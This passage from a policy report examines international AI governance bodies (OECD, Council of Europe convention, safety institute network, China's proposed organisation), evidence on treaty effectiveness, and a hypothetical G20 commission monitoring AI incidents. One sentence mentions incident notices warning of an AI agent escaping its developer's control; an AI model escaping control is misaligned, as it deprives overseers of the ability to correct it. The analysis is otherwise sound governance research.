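The OECD has done some of both tasks. It wrote the AI principles that the G20 copied in 2019 and now runs a reporting scheme for developers. It also hosts the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU launched in 2020 to put principles into practice through research. The partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024, which gave it 44 members, including India and Brazil but not China.

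The reporting scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan led in 2023. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) traces the work behind that initiative to 2016. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire on how they follow the code. It covers seven areas, including how they test for risks, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

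The OECD scheme monitors companies but does not verify what they report. If a company writes that outside experts tested its model for dangerous capabilities, the OECD publishes the statement without asking to see the tests. A company that does not take part faces no penalty. The scheme is still useful to investors and journalists, who can compare companies' answers and ask why one left something out.

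The OECD also tracks harm from AI through an incident monitor. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) use its data to show that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor finds incidents through news reports, so part of that rise comes from journalists' growing interest in AI. An AI commission would need to know how often systems fail, but a count of incidents does not identify which governments or companies broke a commitment.

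### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members, and too few had done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration and is not bound unless it ratifies the treaty.

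Countries that ratify the treaty promise that the use of AI on their territory will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have a way to complain and enough information to do so. These principles are similar to the OECD's, but they are legally binding.

Each member of the treaty must report on what it has done to a conference of all the members, within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can make recommendations but has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Governments can exempt activities that protect national security. They can either apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore ratify the treaty and still place few new duties on a frontier developer.

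### The network of safety institutes

Some governments have set up institutes that can run their own tests on frontier models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later ten members formed a network in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. Chesterman and Hall give the network's present name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which no longer includes the word "safety".

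The network's most useful work has been joint testing. In 2025 its institutes ran the same tests on the same models in ten languages, and later tested AI agents together, to find out why their results differed. This work is important for monitoring because if one country's institute passes a model that another's fails, neither government can show that the other has broken a promise until they agree on how to run the test.

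Each government pays for its own institute. Britain's is among the largest, with an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, more than four times that of the Financial Stability Board. Most institutes examine models by agreement with the developer, who can refuse. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and fine them. The network does not add to these powers.

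### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the United States published a plan for dominance in AI. In *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*, Cairns quotes Li's complaint that AI governance was "still fragmented". Chinese officials wanted to base the organisation in Shanghai and said it would help countries align their development plans, rules and technical standards.

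China's top diplomat again called for an AI cooperation organisation in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). At the next Shanghai conference, on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). The proposal attracts countries mainly by offering technology and training. Governments might eventually use the organisation to agree on common principles, but China did not propose that it carry out inspections.

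Some support for China's approach comes from outside the government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh prepared their report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and present the proposal as a Chinese contribution to global governance. Danil Kerimi, who helped to design the G20 Coordinating Committee in 2020, is listed as a contributor. The report puts the UN at the centre of the system.

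### What each body can check

The table sets these bodies against the commission's two tasks.

| | Start and members | Money and staff | Defines principles | Monitors | Checks it can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel** | August 2025; 40 experts | Donations and UN staff; no budget of its own | No | Research, but not conduct | None |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | September 2025; open to all UN members | Donations and UN staff | Possibly from 2027 | No | None |
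| **OECD and Global Partnership on AI** | Partnership 2020, merged 2024; 44 members | OECD staff | Yes, since 2019 | Publishes companies' own answers | None |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Opened September 2024; countries that ratify | Council of Europe staff | Yes, in a treaty | Members report on themselves | A report from each member; no inspections |
| **Network of institutes** | November 2024; ten founding members | Each government funds its own institute | No | Tests models jointly | None; the EU has powers under its own law |
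| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Proposed July 2025; 28 countries formed AI partnerships with China in July 2026 | Headquarters proposed for Shanghai | Would help to align national rules | Not proposed | Not proposed |

In the hypothetical blackout dispute, Sudova could use almost all of these bodies and still not get the company's logs. Its minister could raise the case at the Global Dialogue, and the scientific panel could write a brief on AI in electricity grids. The company might have described its safety tests in the OECD questionnaire, if it had chosen to answer. Sudova's own institute could test the software Sudova had bought, which might reveal the fault without the logs. The Council of Europe's treaty might help if Norland had ratified it, but Norland would decide how to apply it to the company.

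### The American and Chinese positions at the 2026 summits

The two leading AI powers have moved further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Their disagreement was already visible at the Global Dialogue's launch in September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that only the United States pushed back, with Michael Kratsios taking the position he repeated five months later in New Delhi. China supported a global framework in which every country had a say.

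China's position is popular with developing countries, and China has so far given up little by holding it. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China asked it to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue". Nothing China has supported at the UN would require its own developers to let outsiders test their models.

The United States cooperates with other countries on AI, but it prefers smaller groups such as the G7. The G7's Évian summit in June 2026 came days after an American order stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that the company had to cut off every customer to comply. The suspension lasted 18 days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify".

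At the summit, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme concerning which countries should have access to American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. It could give allies some protection against another sudden cut-off. But the US government had just shown that it could withdraw access by order, so it would have a strong say in who counted as trusted. Li (2026) observes in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the AI companies at the summit asked for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

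That same week, China was making developing countries a different offer, which Stan describes as free AI. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a bitter dispute broke out in the American AI industry the following month over Chinese models that anyone can download.

This competition weakens one of the few incentives an international body could offer. Suppose the trusted partners had to accept audits of their data centres in return for access to American models. Sudova might agree if it had no alternative, but it would have much less reason to if it could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good without an audit. China would face the same problem if it attached safety conditions to its own models and the United States did not. Each country can therefore undercut the other's conditions, and only a joint agreement would prevent this.

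After Trump and Xi met earlier in 2026, US and Chinese officials planned a dialogue on AI risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments exchange technical practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms-control treaty. It suggests that they discuss cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable systems, but leave out export controls and access to American models. It also recommends that technical experts attend alongside senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

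The next summit, in Washington on 25 September, produced little more. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". They agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

The divide affects some kinds of body more than others. The UN panel can summarise published research without American support, and the OECD can collect questionnaires without China. A body that monitored frontier developers would need access to American and Chinese companies, and neither government has offered that access to a body in which the other takes part. The proposed system of incident notices might be easier to accept, since each government would presumably decide what to report. A government could use it to warn the other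 about an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, but the notices would not show whether either country was keeping a promise to test its models.

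## Why some bodies work and others fail

The AI bodies of 2026 are too new to judge by their results. However, researchers have measured what became of hundreds of older treaties and organisations. Their figures are a useful check on the case histories, because a few famous cases can support almost any lesson.

### What treaties have changed

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues spent ten years collecting every statistical study they could find of a treaty's effects. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that a search of 24,096 records yielded 224 studies. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

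The team compared results as different as tariff cuts and children's health by converting each to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cut pollution by 2% with a standard error of 1% would score 2, and so would one that cut it by 20% with a standard error of 10%. The pooled scores show how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is.

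Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. In these five fields, treaties with penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without penalties, perhaps because a country that breaks one already risks losing business abroad. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, a review of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also finds a positive average effect on trade.

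The result for oversight and transparency weakens the case for a commission like Manning's, which would do little beyond monitoring its members. But the team could analyse only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and a small set of studies can easily miss a real effect. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

Some findings favour the G20 as a venue. Treaties tended to have smaller effects when more countries joined the negotiations, and treaties negotiated through economic organisations, such as the OECD, did better than those from UN agencies. However, economic organisations mostly produce economic treaties, so the better results may be due to the subject rather than the venue.

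### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, argued that countries keep most of their treaties even when they face little threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or social and economic changes outside a government's control. On this view, an AI commission should clarify its rules, help governments that struggle to follow them, and publish what each government is doing.

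Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996) agreed that compliance with treaties was high but disputed that this made enforcement unnecessary. They imagined a school board member checking whether budget cuts had hurt the local school orchestras. She finds few mistakes at 15 concerts, even though the orchestras now rehearse 75% less. However, they may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

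Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two countries each charge a 100% tariff and agree to reduce it. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps it, and in their model this temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5% interest rate, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

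Cold War arms control supports the argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so it was easy to keep. When members of the GATT created the WTO, they made deeper commitments and also made penalties much harder to block. The American-Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 fit the argument less well, because they required large cuts without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That explanation suits the 1991 treaty better than the 1987 one, which came four years before the Soviet Union ended.

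The Chayeses argued that the likelihood of discovery can deter cheating even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues replied that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The record supports Downs and colleagues. Exposure did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but countries on the FATF's grey list do change their laws, because banks react to the list.

### Organisations that live on without achieving much

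Many organisations keep going without succeeding. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. If it still met, she counted it as alive when its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and other basic characteristics would predict, and as a zombie when they traded less. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

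The test for being alive is lenient. It uses a prediction of how much the countries would trade without any agreement, so an organisation can pass without having any effect. The 52% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share that worked.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its staff there for hardship. Staff in Gaborone, Botswana, where the Southern African Development Community has its headquarters, received no hardship pay. A rival trade bloc with a largely similar membership was based in Lusaka, Zambia, where the premium rose from 10% in 1997 to 20% in 2007. Hardship pay could also reflect problems in the surrounding region, but the result held when Gray adjusted for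 region, members' income and conflict.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to die, and security organisations more likely. Her data exclude bodies created by other organisations and informal bodies without a treaty or similar legal instrument, so they would not cover a commission that the G20 set up by declaration.

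Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations to find out why some survive and others die. The size of the secretariat stood out, and they estimate that since 1945 organisations with more than 50 staff have been about a tenth as likely to die in any given year as smaller ones. Flexible treaty terms, such as the right to withdraw, made no clear difference.

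Staff probably protect organisations less than the figure suggests. Records for dead organisations are poor, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, so some dead organisations may have had more staff than anyone recorded. Debre and Dijkstra also accept that powerful countries may pay for large staffs in the organisations they already want to keep.

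An international body needs enough staff, and those staff need freedom to do their jobs. Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* uses government evaluations to compare the performance of 53 organisations. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) both had nearly universal membership, a mandate for food security and about 4,000 full-time staff, but the WFP was among the best performers and the FAO among the worst. Lall argues that the main obstacle to good performance is member governments using an organisation for their own ends. A later book, *Making International Institutions Work*, finds that performance correlates with the independence officials say they have, but not with the independence granted by formal rules. A charter clause would therefore not be enough to protect an AI commission's staff. However, the evaluations came from donor governments,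 which may find it easier to recognise success in delivering food than in setting standards.

### Six explanations and ten cases

The case histories suggest six explanations for why some bodies work: the leading powers consented, the body had something to count or inspect, staying out brought serious disadvantages, the body had its own staff and money, its mandate was narrow (confined to one technology or activity), or a catastrophe preceded it. The table applies these explanations to ten cases.

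| | Leading powers agreed | Countable object | Costly to stay out | Own staff and money | Narrow mandate | Prior catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | No | Yes | No | Planned | Yes | Yes | Never adopted |
| **IAEA safeguards** | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | 12 years earlier | Probably slowed the spread of bombs; failed in North Korea |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | To a ban, not to inspections | No | No | Staff of four | Yes | No | Large secret Soviet programme |
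| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Earlier use in war | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| **Cartagena Protocol** | No | Partly | No | Little | Yes | No | New laws and a database; effect on trade unclear |
| **ICANN** | The US did; others objected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly all networks use the common root |
| **ITU radio rules** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Prevent accidental interference, not jamming |
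| **WTO disputes** | Yes, until the US blocked appeals | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rulings still issued; losers can block them by appealing |
| **Financial Stability Board** | Yes | Partly | Little | 38 staff; the BIS pays | No | Yes | Members adopted early reforms more fully than later ones |
| **FATF** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Small staff at the OECD | Yes | No | Countries change laws; little measured effect on crime |

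The Baruch Plan and the 2001 inspection protocol for biological weapons each failed because a great power rejected it. But the consent of the leading powers is not enough, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Some bodies work without a leading power. The MPIA hears trade appeals without the United States, and Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that the departure of a region's dominant country can prompt reform or make an organisation more resilient. A body mainly needs the countries whose conduct it is meant to change. An appeals court can serve any group of countries that uses it, but a monitor of frontier AI without the United States would have few leading developers to monitor.

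Inspectors could verify the destruction of chemical weapons but not biological ones, partly because chemical weapons gave them something to count. Measurement has not always been enough, however. Uranium was measurable in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, and accurate measurements did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Measurement is not always necessary either, since countries respond to the Financial Action Task Force's assessments even though nobody can reliably count laundered money.

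The explanation that best fits the table is how much outsiders lose by staying out. ICANN, the ITU's radio rules, the WTO and the FATF all influence conduct, and those who stay outside or ignore them lose a lot. Countries lose little by staying out of the Biological Weapons Convention or the Cartagena Protocol. The pattern also agrees with Poirier and Hoffman's findings on trade treaties and penalties. North Korea is an exception, because its government accepted isolation in order to get a bomb. The Financial Stability Board is another, because its members adopted many costly reforms without facing a formal penalty, although the 2008 crisis had shown them the damage weak rules could do.

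Staff and money matter more in the statistical evidence than in these ten cases. The Financial Stability Board has shaped banking rules worldwide with a staff of 38, while researchers can ignore the registry of gene-editing trials run by the WHO, a far larger organisation. The Board can stay small because its members' own regulators examine the banks.

A narrow mandate explains the least about why some bodies work. The Biological Weapons Convention covers one kind of weapon and the Baruch Plan covered one technology, while the WTO and the Financial Stability Board have broad remits. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with broad purposes last longer, probably because they can take on new work when their original work ends, though they may survive without being useful. A narrow mandate can still help secure consent, as when ICANN's ban on regulating content gave China less reason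 to leave the common root.

Manning's claim about catastrophe fits the Financial Stability Board and few others, since neither Hiroshima nor the anthrax letters produced an agreement. ICANN, the FATF and the scientists' rules on recombinant DNA were all created without a disaster. Even in the Board's case, the 2008 crisis may only have sped up work that existing institutions made possible.

Ten cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the table covers at most ten. The features also tend to occur together, since governments that want a body to succeed usually pay for it. Another reader might change several of the "partly" entries. A single case can refute the claim that a feature is always necessary or always enough, and the exceptions above do so for all six. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared 561 organisations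 and also found no single cause that explained why organisations ended or survived. Different combinations of causes led to the same result.

### Monitoring one principle

Manning's principle of transparency in failure requires that someone be able to explain how and why an AI system made a harmful decision. If G20 leaders created a commission by declaration to monitor this principle alone, they would first have to turn it into a rule. For example, the rule might cover any incident in which an AI system helped to cause a death or cut off an essential service to 100,000 people for an hour. The operator would have three days to notify its national regulator. The developer would have 30 days to give its logs, test records and a written explanation to the regulators in its own country and the operator's.

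After the invented blackout, Sudova's grid operator would notify the country's regulator, which would inform the commission. The commission would then ask Norland for the developer's explanation. Norland has reason to keep quiet, but Sudova has good reason to report the incident. If the same software failed inside Norland, no foreign government would report it, so the commission would also need to search the news, as the OECD's incident monitor does.

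With two lists of incidents, the commission could estimate how many it had missed. Suppose governments report 60 incidents in a year, a news search finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The news search has found 40 of the government's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, the total is:

**estimated incidents = (60 × 80) ÷ 40 = 120**

The two lists together contain 100 different incidents, so about 20 are missing from both. Governments have reported only half of the estimated total. The method assumes the lists are independent, but press coverage probably pushes governments to report, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

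Without anyone's permission, the commission could read Norland's laws to see whether they require disclosure after an accident, and record whether the explanation arrived within 30 days. With Sudova's help, it could compare the developer's logs with the grid operator's records of the commands it received. Sudova's experts could also rerun the software under the same conditions.

The commission could detect altered logs if the developer deposited a digital fingerprint of them with it each day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it would no longer match if anyone edited the file later. Like an IAEA seal, it would reveal tampering, and it would do so without disclosing trade secrets. It would not reveal events that the developer had never recorded.

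The "why" in Manning's principle is harder to monitor than the "how". Logs may show that the software misread a sensor and shut down a third of the power stations, but they may not show why a large neural network treated that reading as an emergency. The developer may not know either. The commission could grade the account of events strictly, but it would have to accept an honest "we do not know" about the cause, which it would sometimes struggle to tell from evasion.

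If Norland refused to cooperate, a commission founded by declaration could only name it in a published table. Members could add a penalty without a treaty if each agreed to stop its public utilities from buying from developers whose governments refused. Suppose a Norland developer earns $300 million a year from utilities in other member countries, and disclosing its records would cost it $100 million a year in lost trade secrets. If countries with two-thirds of that business kept their promise, the developer would lose $200 million a year by refusing, so it would do better to disclose. It would do better to refuse if the countries that kept their promise had only a quarter of the business, since it would then lose $75 million a year. Buyers might have no good substitute for a leading frontier model, in which case fewer countries would keep the promise.

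The number of staff would depend mostly on the threshold for an incident. If each investigation took one analyst six weeks, 120 incidents a year would take 720 weeks of work, enough to occupy 16 to 17 analysts working 44 weeks a year. Adding a dozen people to review members' laws and ten for legal work, computing and administration would bring the total to about 39. The Financial Stability Board had a similar staff of 38, who cost 15.2 million Swiss francs a year, though AI specialists might cost more. A staff of four, like the Biological Weapons Convention's, could do little more than file the reports.

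A much lower threshold would make the commission unmanageable. The OECD's monitor recorded more than 7,900 incidents in 2024. If each took one analyst six weeks, the commission would need nearly 1,100 analysts, more than twice the OPCW's entire staff. Testing frontier models would also be expensive, so the commission would have to rely on national institutes to do it. With a staff of 39, it would still be among the small organisations that Debre and Dijkstra found more likely to cease to exist.

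### Reasons to start with a weak body

The best argument for founding a weak commission is that governments can strengthen an existing body faster than they can create a new one. The G20 did this when it turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, and the IAEA's members did it when they widened inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. If Manning is right that governments will act on AI only after a disaster, a commission that already had staff, an agreed definition of an incident and several years of records would give them something to build on.

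Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation that keeps meeting through a long period without progress can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and working contacts until political conditions improve. Her earlier study includes the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade bloc whose members met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years. This shows that a dormant body can meet again, although a meeting alone is limited progress after such a long gap.

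Organisations that close can also leave something useful behind. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) studied 26 major international organisations that governments had terminated, and found that legal arrangements or assets passed to successors in 21 cases. The International Refugee Organization, for example, shaped the design of the UN refugee agency that followed it. An AI commission that failed could leave its incident records and reporting forms to another body.

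The WHO's framework convention on tobacco control grew stronger over time. Its members added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* also describes how the convention helped Uruguay defend its tobacco laws before a tribunal. But the convention was a binding treaty from the start, and a G20 declaration would carry less weight in court.

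Negotiating a treaty may itself change how governments behave. Poirier and Hoffman found larger effects when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that public attention and contact between officials during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligations that follow. If so, even a non-binding agreement could bring some of the benefit. But governments may instead sign treaties when they have already begun to change course, in which case the negotiations would explain less of the effect.

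### How a weak body could do harm

Hoffman draws a harsher conclusion from the same research in his article for Democracy Without Borders. He writes that without enforcement, treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort and could cause harm. His main example, in the brief with Poirier, is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associate with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. This evidence is weak because almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

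The concern that governments could get credit too easily is more convincing for an AI commission. Norland's government could point to its membership whenever a customer asked about safety, and could oppose a domestic regulator by arguing that an international body was already dealing with the problem. The Soviet Union's declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention were misleading in this way, and the G20's perfect score for its New Delhi promise on AI could be too.

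Another objection is that a weak body uses up effort that could go elsewhere. Soft law can take years of work and change little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad in four rich countries. Most interviewees saw no significant policy change as a direct result of the code, either 11 months or four years after its adoption. A new commission would also compete with the OECD, the UN panel and the national institutes for a small number of experts. The statistical evidence for this worry is limited, though. Gray's 2018 study and Debre and Dijkstra's both tested whether organisations with more competitors were more likely to die, and neither found a clear link.

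A weak commission might also stay weak, as the Internet Governance Forum has. Under consensus rules, any member could block new powers, and a government that had joined because membership required little would have good reason to block them.

Whether a weak commission would do more good than harm depends largely on who controls what it publishes. If members had to approve each report by consensus, Norland could remove its own refusal from the published table, and the commission would give credit without evidence. If the staff could publish every incident report and every refusal without the members' approval, Sudova's grid operator, insurers and journalists could use the information even if the G20 did nothing with it. Lall's findings suggest that promising independence in the charter would not be enough. The staff would also need money that an offended government could not withdraw, and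 allies outside government who would protest if a report were suppressed.
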